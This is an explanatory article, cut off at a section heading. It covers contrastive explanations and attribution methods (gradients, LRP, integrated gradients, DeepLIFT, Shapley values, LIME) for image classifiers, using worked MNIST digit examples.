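# Contrastive explanations and saliency masks for image classifiers

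## What does a contrastive explanation of an image classifier explain?

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. A contrastive explanation gives the reason it assigned one label rather than another, for example why it labelled a handwritten digit an 8 and not a 3. Researchers often present the explanation as a mask or heatmap over the image, marking pixels that favour the label, pixels that count against it, or empty places where extra ink would change the label.

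Handwritten digits are a common test case. The MNIST dataset holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, with a light digit on a black background, so a classifier takes 784 numbers as input and assigns one of ten classes. The images are small enough for a person to inspect a mask almost pixel by pixel, and most people have some idea of what separates an 8 from a 3. A simple linear classifier gets about 12 percent of the digits wrong, and a single convolutional network (one that scans the image with small filters) about 0.25 percent.

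### Scores, margins and maps

A neural network classifier computes one raw score, the logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for a digit with logits z₀ to z₉,

p(8) = exp(z₈) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉)).

The label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Every class's probability has the same denominator, so dividing p(8) by p(3) cancels it, and the logarithm of the ratio is z₈ − z₃. This difference is the margin between the two classes, which shows which has the larger logit and by how much. If the logit for 8 falls by two and the logit for 3 falls by three, the margin rises by one in favor of 8, even though the logit for 8 has dropped. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept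 Importance*, take the margin as the quantity to explain, and *DiffGradCAM* (2025) bases its heatmaps on the same difference when there are two classes.

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its contribution to a chosen output, positive for support and negative for opposition. Contributions are relative to a neutral reference input, usually an all-black image for MNIST. A pointwise map explains one class's score, while a contrastive map explains the difference between that score and those of one or more rival classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of explanations partly on this distinction. A mask is a selection of pixels, and a simple way to make one is to keep only the top fraction of pixels in an attribution map. A map or mask is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and one that looks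 sensible to a person may not be faithful.

### Why P rather than Q?

The contrastive question comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) discusses it, starting from the view that people explain a phenomenon by giving its causes. Any event has many causes, but people cite only a few of them. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock food. Both can be right, because they are making different comparisons. The peasant is explaining why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why it came to India rather than to other countries.

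Lipton calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil." For a classifier, the fact is the predicted class and the foil is the class it is compared with.

Explaining why a classifier labelled an image 8 rather than 3 takes more than explaining the 8 and adding that the classifier gives only one label. Lipton rejects this two-step account because it falsely implies that whatever explains a fact against one incompatible foil explains it against all of them. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but it does not explain why Johnson beat Williams, who is also an altitude specialist. A pointwise map for the 8 has the same defect, since it stays the same whether the foil is a 3, a 5 or a 0.

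Lipton himself proposes looking for a cause of the fact that has no corresponding cause in the case of the foil. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, provided that Jones did not also have syphilis. In formal logic, *Why this and not that?* (2025) bases its definitions partly on this proposal. But Lipton admits that it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients, whereas "Why is this image an 8 rather than a 3?" concerns a single image.

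There are two ways to address this. The classifier also computes a score for 3 on the same image, so one can compare how each pixel affects that score and the score for the current label. Or one can alter the image to find out which changes would turn the label into 3. The two approaches can mark different pixels, as the worked example below shows.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to computer science with a survey of more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main finding is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unstated. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Asked why a picture shows a spider instead of a beetle, the program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings.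 *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar example with photographs, in which a spout may be enough to explain "teapot rather than vase" without fully explaining why the vessel is a teapot.

A cause shared by the fact and the foil doesn't explain why one happened rather than the other, even if it is a real cause. For example, "because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor one of why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action equally well. Miller adds that a pair of complete explanations, one for P and one for Q, doesn't use the contrast either. A heatmap for 8 beside a heatmap for 3 is such a pair, and the viewer still has to work out the difference.

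Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who disagree that all why-questions have a hidden foil. They hold that some questions, often those that come from curiosity, are about the plain fact. On that view, a pointwise map is a legitimate answer to "why 8?", but not to someone who wanted to know why the answer was not 3.

The choice of foil also affects how much a contrastive explanation tells us. An MNIST image has nine possible foils, and a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, has 999. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed all 999 contrasts for a photograph of a bull-mastiff and concluded that most of them give effectively the same explanation. The map marks the dog's face whether the foil is a golf ball or a minibus, but it marks the snout when the foil is a boxer, a similar breed. Their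 map for "why spoonbill?" covers the bird's body, while their map for "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" picks out the neck. This fits Lipton's remark that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with much in common, so that the differences stand out, which is also why the 3 is a good foil for the 8.

### A worked example with four parts

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, 8 and 3, and its inputs are four parts of a digit instead of 784 pixels: the right arcs, the left arcs, the middle bar, and an extra stroke where an ordinary 8 has no ink. Each input is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is blank. The image to explain is (1, 1, 1, 0), an 8 with both sets of arcs, the bar, and no extra stroke. Each class's logit is the weighted sum of the inputs, using that class's weights. With a black reference, each part's contribution is its weight times its input.

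| Part | Input | Weight for 8 | Weight for 3 | Contribution to 8 | Contribution to 3 | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arcs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Left arcs | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Middle bar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra stroke | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The logits are 6 and 2, so the margin is 4 and softmax gives the 8 a probability of about 98 percent. These numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. Real networks are not linear, so dividing their scores among pixels takes more than one multiplication per part.

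The pointwise map for 8 is (2, 3, 1, 0), so all three visible parts support the 8. The contrastive map is (−1, 5, 0, 0). The middle bar's value falls to 0 because it adds as much to the score for 3 as to the score for 8, like the heat in the story of Elizabeth and the door. The right arcs' value becomes negative because they add 2 to the score for 8 and 3 to the score for 3, so they support "8" but oppose "8 rather than 3". Only the left arcs favour the 8 over the 3, which matches how most people would tell the digits apart.

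Removing the arcs confirms the signs. Without the left arcs, the logits for 8 and 3 are 3 and 4, so the margin is −1 and the label becomes 3. Without the right arcs, the logits are 4 and −1, so the margin rises from 4 to 5 even though the logit for 8 falls by 2.

Another weakness of a pointwise map is that it depends partly on something with no bearing on the choice between classes, as Wang and Wang (2022) demonstrate for linear models in *Why Not Other Classes?* Adding the same amount to one feature's weight in every class shifts all the logits equally, so no prediction or probability changes for any image. In the example, adding 10 to the middle bar's weight in both classes gives logits of 16 and 12 and the same margin of 4. But the pointwise map for 8 becomes (2, 3, 11, 0), which makes the bar look like the main reason for the label. The contrastive map is still (−1, 5, 0, 0).

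The same pattern appears in real networks. Visser and colleagues extracted ten visual concepts from an ImageNet network's internal responses to beagles, and measured how much each contributed to the margin between beagle and English foxhound, a breed the network often confuses with it. One of the beagle concepts had a strongly negative contribution, meaning that it favoured the foxhound. They also split each contribution into its effects on the two logits, which separates evidence that the classes share from evidence that raises one logit and lowers the other. By this measure, the right arcs and middle bar of the invented 8 are shared evidence, and the left arcs are directly contrastive. For the beagle and the foxhound, several important concepts were largely shared, and their effects on the two logits partly cancelled out. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared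 with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often.

Wang and Wang give the example of a photograph of a black-footed albatross. Their network gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar, a similar bird, 0.731. They made pointwise heatmaps for both classes with Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on a class's score, and both heatmaps highlighted the bird. They then blurred the pixels with negative values on the albatross map, which should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they did the same with a contrastive version of the map, the probability rose to 0.835.

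*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) provides broader evidence than a single photograph. The reviewers repeated the original paper's experiments with their own code, including a test on nine networks in which they made small changes to ImageNet photographs, following the signs of a map. Changes based on a class's own logit raised that logit, while changes based on a contrast with its leading rivals raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. The reviewers could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, which they attributed to undocumented choices in how to draw them, so the measurements support the contrastive maps better than the pictures do.

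### Three ways to oppose a label

In the saliency literature, a pixel can "oppose" a label in three ways, and masks that look alike can show different ones.

A pixel may lower the predicted class's own score, in which case it is negative on a pointwise map. No part of the invented image lowers the score for 8, where the contributions are 2, 3, 1 and 0, but the left arcs lower the score for 3.

A region that is negative on the contrastive map may still raise the predicted class's score, but raise the foil's score by more. The right arcs, for example, are positive on the pointwise map for 8 and negative on the contrastive map. They count against the 8 only relative to a particular foil, and could count in favour of the 8 if the foil were another digit.

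The pixel may also be blank in a place where a stroke would change the label. Adding the extra stroke to the example lowers the score for 8 by 3 and raises the score for 3 by 2. The logits become 3 and 4, so the margin falls to −1 and the label changes to 3, as it does when the left arcs are removed. Yet the left arcs contribute 5 and the blank contributes 0, because any weight times an input of zero is zero. Finding such places takes a different kind of search. One well-known method looks for "pertinent negatives", small sets of blank pixels that would change the label if filled in.

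The missing stroke contributes zero because the reference is black. With a mid-grey reference, where every input is 0.5, it contributes −5 × (0 − 0.5) = 2.5 to the margin and counts as support for the 8. This is reasonable, since a stroke in that spot would count against the 8 and its absence therefore favours the 8.

Most of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are blank, and few of those blanks matter to any one contrast. Lipton faced the same problem with absences in general. If Monash University invited the philosopher David Lewis and Oxford did not, that explains why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Cambridge may not have invited him either, but that is irrelevant to this contrast. Lipton left open how to determine in general which absences are relevant. For a classifier, one can at least test blank pixels by filling them in and recomputing the margin.

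## How is a digit's score divided among pixels for and against it?

In a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution to a class's logit is its weight times its value. A neural network has no fixed weight for a pixel, because the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the others. Most of this dependence comes from nonlinear steps between the layers. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each method in this section replaces the weight with another number, which determines what a plus or a minus on the map means.

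In the formulas below, f is the logit of one class, xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the image, and rᵢ is its value in the reference.

### Gradients

The simplest substitute is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the logit changes as pixel i gets brighter. A single backward pass computes it for every pixel. A positive gradient means slightly more ink at that spot would raise the score, and a negative one means it would lower it. The gradient doesn't show whether the ink already there supports the class, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) also points out. For the four-part digit in the previous section, the gradient of the margin is (−1, 5, 0, −5). The last value belongs to the blank where an extra stroke would favour the 3, so the gradient reflects the missing stroke, while weight times input gives that part zero.

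However, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole score. Researchers call this problem saturation.

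Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which in a linear classifier is again weight times input. A positive score now means that the ink present adds to the logit, judging by the current rate of change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the scores also add up to the logit in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that neurons add to their inputs), because doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. Most networks have biases, and the sum can then be far from the logit. For example, a single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs only 0.1 at an input of 10.1, but gradient times input gives the input a score of 10.1 and leaves −10 to the bias. At an input of 9.9, both the output and the score are zero. Saturation also remains a problem, since a pixel with a gradient of zero scores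 zero whatever its value.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j has an amount of relevance, Rⱼ, which the method divides among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and its connection to j has weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its share is

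Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The relevances in each layer, including the pixel layer, add up to the class's score. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this the layer-wise conservation principle. Pixels with positive relevance count for the class, and those with negative relevance count against it.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. Their sum is 2, so the shares are 3 and −1. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9 instead, their sum is only 0.1, and the shares become 60 and −58. They still add up to 2, but the map shows strong support next to strong opposition. The usual remedy is to add a constant, ε, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the network's last layer, which would reduce the shares here to about 5.5 and −5.3, but they would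 no longer add up to 2. Other versions of the rule give extra weight to positive contributions, so the balance of support and opposition on an LRP map depends partly on which rule the user picks.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the original LRP rules, without changes for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

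### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' answer to saturation was to look at the gradient along the whole way from the reference to the image. For a black reference, this amounts to fading the digit in from black and averaging each pixel's gradient over the fade. The integrated gradient of pixel i is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at r + α(x − r) as α goes from 0 to 1.

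In the saturation example, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of ½ by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

In general, the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so a score of −2 means that the pixel accounts for a fall of 2 in the logit on the way from the reference to the image. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of f(x) − f(r), and recommend checking the total each time.

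Because integrated gradients covers the whole path, its scores can disagree with how the network behaves at the image itself. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. At (4, 4), integrated gradients from a zero reference gives scores of 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5) it gives 2.5 and 3.5, which makes x₂ look more important, although the output at both points is three times as sensitive to x₁. They also prove that, for piecewise-linear networks, a map with one number per input cannot in general both be complete and depend only on the linear piece that contains the image. There is therefore a choice between a map that divides the digit's score among the pixels and one that shows how changing each pixel would affect that score.

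Recent work has mostly changed the path. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle, far from the point they were explaining. The integrated gradients at that point changed a good deal when the bump crossed the straight line from the reference to the point. Their alternative, Reveal-IG, starts from random noise rather than one reference image, gradually narrows the noise around the image being explained, and divides up the change in the network's average output. Reveal-IG weakened the effect but did not remove it. It took about 1.1 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.165 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients. Its scores add up to the change in the average output under noise, not the change in the logit.

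### DeepLIFT: differences instead of rates

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, does without a path. It runs the network on the reference and on the image and compares each neuron's activation in the two runs. For a neuron t with activation t⁰ on the reference, the difference-from-reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution C(Δxᵢ, Δt), and requires that

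Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this requirement summation-to-delta. It is completeness applied at every neuron, not only at the output. A pixel's contribution is positive if its difference from the reference pushed the logit up from its reference value, and negative if it pushed the logit down.

Summation-to-delta leaves open how to split the total, so DeepLIFT needs a rule for each kind of layer and a way to connect the layers. The connection uses multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

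m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx.

It resembles a derivative, except that it covers the whole step from the reference to the image and not an infinitely small one. Multipliers follow a chain rule like that of derivatives. For a pixel xᵢ, hidden neurons yⱼ and a logit z,

m(Δxᵢ, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) × m(Δyⱼ, Δz).

A program can therefore work back from the logit to the pixels in one pass, then multiply each pixel's difference from the reference by that pixel's multiplier.

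The **Linear rule** applies to layers that compute weighted sums, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference, and each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ. The rule also keeps separate totals for the positive contributions, Δy⁺, and the negative ones, Δy⁻.

The **Rescale rule** covers nonlinear functions with one input, such as the ReLU. It assigns all of Δy to that input, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. For a ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input of 10.1, the multiplier is 0.1/10.1 and the contribution is 0.1, which equals the output. The contribution does not jump as the input passes 10.

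The Rescale rule also handles saturation. Suppose y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), which reaches its maximum of 1 once i₁ + i₂ reaches 1. When the inputs change from a reference of (0, 0) to (1, 1), the quantity inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is the ratio of these changes, (−1)/(−2) = ½. Each input lowers the quantity inside the ReLU by 1, which lowers the ReLU's output by ½ and raises y by ½. The two contributions add up to 1, even though both gradients are zero at (1, 1) and removing either input alone doesn't change y.

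### The minimum of two inputs

The Rescale rule has a weakness of its own, which shows up when a network needs two things together, as it might need both sides of a loop. The simplest such function is min(i₁, i₂). A network can compute it in three steps:

h₁ = i₁ − i₂, h₂ = ReLU(h₁), output = i₁ − h₂.

If i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with a reference of (0, 0), then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 2 and the output is 1. By the Linear rule, i₁ contributes 3 to h₁ and i₂ contributes −1. The ReLU changes its input by 2 and its output by 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1, and the contributions to h₂ are also 3 and −1. The output is i₁ minus h₂, so i₁ gets 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂, the smaller input, gets 0 − (−1) = 1, which is the whole output. Yet i₂ lowers h₂ only because i₁ is positive, and would have no effect on h₂ if i₁ were 0.

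The **RevealCancel rule** was Shrikumar and colleagues' solution. It treats the positive and negative parts of a ReLU's input as two separate things, and measures the effect of each both with and without the other. Writing g for the nonlinear function,

Δy⁺ = ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰)] + ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰ + Δx⁻)],

and Δy⁻ is the same with the plus and minus signs exchanged. The multipliers are then Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻, which may differ from each other.

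In the example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. Adding 3 on its own raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, and adding it after −1 raises the output from 0 to 2, so the average is 2.5. Adding −1 on its own has no effect, and adding it after 3 lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the average is −0.5. The two averages add up to 2, the ReLU's output. i₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. In general, each input gets half of the minimum.

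Researchers disagree about whether the first answer was wrong. Integrated gradients also gives everything to the smaller input, because i₂ is smaller along the whole path. Shrikumar and colleagues call such results misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues say of the same function that preferring one split over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their view is reasonable for small changes, since changing i₁ slightly doesn't affect the output. But a mask usually marks pixels to keep or erase, and erasing either input takes the output to zero, so the even split seems the better description for that purpose.

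Rescale sometimes works better than RevealCancel. If a neuron's input is only noise and stays below the neuron's threshold, Rescale assigns it no contribution, but RevealCancel may assign its positive and negative parts sizeable contributions that cancel out. On simulated DNA data, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. On MNIST, where they tested the maps by erasing pixels to turn one digit into another, Rescale did worse than RevealCancel.

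A more general objection is that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a pair. Both methods build a pixel's score from finite steps through the hidden neurons, so the score depends on which hidden neurons the network has. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because its scores depend only on the function the network computes.

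### Shapley values and LIME

Measuring an effect both with and without something else, and then averaging, is an idea from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players by letting them join one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each adds on joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). If v(S) is the score when the classifier has only the pixels in the set S, and n is the number of pixels, pixel i gets

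φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not include i, and |S| is the number of pixels in S. A positive value means that adding the pixel raises the score on average, over all the stages at which it could arrive. For min(3, 1), whichever input comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets ½, as with RevealCancel.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, this is the only additive division with three properties. The scores must add up to the total being divided, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination. The proof does not determine v, however. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the user has to replace the missing ones, and can use black, the average of the training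 images, or values that fit the pixels still present. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that these choices give different Shapley values when features depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels do.

The exact calculation is also infeasible for images, because an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of pixels, a number with 237 digits. In practice, methods approximate it. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for the network's small components and combines them by passing DeepLIFT's multipliers back through the network. Kernel SHAP instead builds on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an earlier method that needs no access to the inside of the network.

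LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. It divides the image into superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies with some of the patches replaced by an average of their surroundings. It then records the classifier's score for each copy and fits

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is intact and 0 if it is not. The fit minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here L is the squared error over the copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. A positive coefficient φᵢ means that copies with the patch intact tend to score higher.

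LIME's coefficients need not add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee show that they become Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives a copy with k of its M patches intact the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches from M. This version of LIME is called Kernel SHAP. With four patches, the weight is 0.25 for copies with one or three patches intact and 0.125 for copies with two. Nearly empty images therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, unlike in LIME's own weighting.

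### Prediction difference analysis

Black or averaged patches can look unlike anything in the training data. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace pixels with plausible values instead. Their method, prediction difference analysis, improves on an earlier one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. It estimates the probability of class c without pixel i by averaging the classifier's output over several sampled values for that pixel. The pixel's score is the "weight of evidence",

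WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i), where odds = p / (1 − p).

A pixel's score is positive if losing the pixel would make the classifier less confident in the class, and negative if it would make the classifier more confident.

Zintgraf and colleagues replaced patches of 10 by 10 pixels with samples that fit a slightly larger surrounding patch. When they replaced single pixels instead, they found the signs hard to interpret. Ten samples per patch were enough, but one photograph still took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face was evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of the body were evidence against it, probably because those parts resembled the network's second-ranked class, white wolf.

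The odds compare a class with all the other classes together, which suggests a difference from the other methods. With only two classes, 8 and 3, the odds of an 8 equal exp(z₈ − z₃), so the score is the change in the margin z₈ − z₃ divided by the natural logarithm of 2. With ten classes, the score contrasts the 8 with the other nine digits as a group.

However, the scores do not sum to any particular quantity, because the method removes one patch at a time. The table compares the methods on the two small functions above, both with reference (0, 0) and output 1. The last row shows the effect of setting one input at a time to zero, a simple version of prediction difference analysis.

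| Method | min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 1) | min(i₁, i₂) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Removing one input at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Removing one input at a time accounts for none of the output in the first case and twice the output in the second.

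### From one logit to the margin

Completeness has a useful consequence for contrastive maps. Suppose a method is complete and uses the same reference r for every class. Its scores for the 8 add up to z₈(x) − z₈(r), and its scores for the 3 add up to z₃(x) − z₃(r). Subtracting one map from the other, pixel by pixel, gives a map that adds up to

[z₈(x) − z₃(x)] − [z₈(r) − z₃(r)],

which is the margin on the image minus the margin on the reference. This holds for integrated gradients, for DeepLIFT, and for Shapley values with a black reference.

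In the four-part example, the second bracket was zero because the reference had logits of zero, so the map added up to the margin itself. A trained network may well favour one digit even on a blank image. If the blank's logit for 3 is one higher than its logit for 8, and the image has a margin of 4 for 8 over 3, the pixel contributions must add up to 4 − (−1) = 5.

The subtraction works this way for logits but not for probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues also advise against dividing up probabilities, because probabilities level off. Suppose a sigmoid function turns a logit x₁ + x₂ into a probability, with both inputs at 0 in the reference. The probability starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets almost all of that rise. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, even though x₁ now adds twice as much to the logit.

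For networks that end in a softmax, they suggest a further adjustment, which is to subtract from each pixel's contribution to a class its average contribution over all n classes:

C′(8) = C(8) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(j).

Subtracting the average corrects the weakness of pointwise maps that Wang and Wang demonstrated. In the four-part example, it changes the map for 8 from (2, 3, 1, 0) to (−0.5, 2.5, 0, 0), so the middle bar no longer contributes. But the average is the same for every class, so subtracting it doesn't change a map of 8 against 3: C′(8) − C′(3) = C(8) − C(3).

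### The reference, and why blank pixels score zero

All these methods except the plain gradient and prediction difference analysis depend on a reference, even if it doesn't appear in the formula. Gradient times input and basic LRP measure from zero, and LIME measures from an image with patches averaged out. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) to show how much the choice of reference matters. From a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. From (1, 0), it gives x₂ the full 1, since x₁ has not changed. Both answers are valid because they compare (1, 1) with different references.

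Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. A softmax classifier cannot give all ten digits a score near zero, because their probabilities must average 0.1 even on a blank image. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against, and for MNIST they choose all zeros because that is the background of the images.

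The blank in the four-part example scores zero, and the same happens in real networks, because integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − rᵢ, DeepLIFT by Δxᵢ, and gradient times input and basic LRP by xᵢ. With a black reference, a black pixel therefore scores zero for every class and every pair of classes. Shapley values with a black reference also give it zero, since adding a black pixel to a black image changes nothing. Lundberg and Lee call this "missingness" and count it among their three desirable properties. So none of these maps can show that an 8 is an 8 partly because a certain stroke is absent, even if we look at more pixels or take more steps along the path.

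A different reference can give a blank a score, as the mid-grey one did earlier. In the four-part example, the reference could be (1, 0, 1, 1), a 3 with the right arcs, the middle bar and the extra stroke but no left arcs. Its margin is −6, which leaves a difference of 10 to explain. The left arcs contribute 5, and so does the blank where the 3 has its extra stroke, since −5 × (0 − 1) = 5. The right arcs and the bar get zero because they match the reference. Sampled values have a similar effect in prediction difference analysis and in SHAP. If other digits often have ink at some spot, replacing a blank there will sometimes add ink, so the blank can get a score.

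Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, met the same problem in medicine, where a disease can show up as something missing. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. An all-zero reference matches those values and suppresses the scores that matter. They instead generate a healthy version of each patient's image and use it as the reference for integrated gradients. On the pressure recordings, the share of the map outside the region marked as diseased dropped from 0.85 with an all-zero reference to 0.72. It fell from 0.92 to 0.85 in chest X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.60 in brain scans. These figures measure agreement with human annotation, which differs somewhat from faithfulness because a classifier may also use information from elsewhere in the image. The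 same method would apply to digits, with a generated 3 as the reference for an 8.

### From a signed map to a mask

Some popular methods discard signs when producing the map. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the standard gradient saliency map as the absolute value of the gradient, which shows where the score is sensitive but not in which direction. Guided backpropagation computes gradients as usual, but sets any negative signal to zero when it passes back through a ReLU. The earlier deconvolutional network also lets only positive signals through. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that both of these methods can therefore fail to highlight pixels that count against a class.

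Colours can also make the sign of a pixel's relevance unclear, because blue can mean different things in different maps. Ayyar and colleagues rescale their maps to run from 0 to 1 and colour them from blue to red, so blue means little relevance. In the LRP maps for tissue images mentioned above, the scale runs from −1 to 1 and blue means evidence against the class.

Turning a signed map into a mask requires choosing whether to rank pixels by their positive scores, negative scores or absolute size, and where to cut off the ranking. For the contrastive map (−1, 5, 0, 0), a mask of the two largest absolute values includes both the left arcs, which support the 8, and the right arcs, which oppose it, while a mask of positive scores contains only the left arcs. Shrikumar and colleagues used positive scores for their erasure test on MNIST, keeping at most 157 pixels, or 20 percent of the image,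 and only those with a positive difference between the two classes. Always keeping 157 pixels would have added zero-scoring or opposing pixels whenever a digit had too few supporting ones.

The scores inside a mask also do not predict the effect of erasing it. In the saturated example, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of ½, but erasing one of them leaves the output at 1. In the example of the minimum, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give the larger input a score of zero, which would keep it out of any mask of supporting pixels, but erasing it changes the output from 1 to 0.

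## How is a map made to explain one class rather than another?

The simplest way to bring in the foil is to subtract its map from the fact's, as in the previous section. Other methods bring it in earlier, by starting the backward pass from a mixture of logits or by changing the image until the network scores the foil above the fact.

### Subtracting the foil's map

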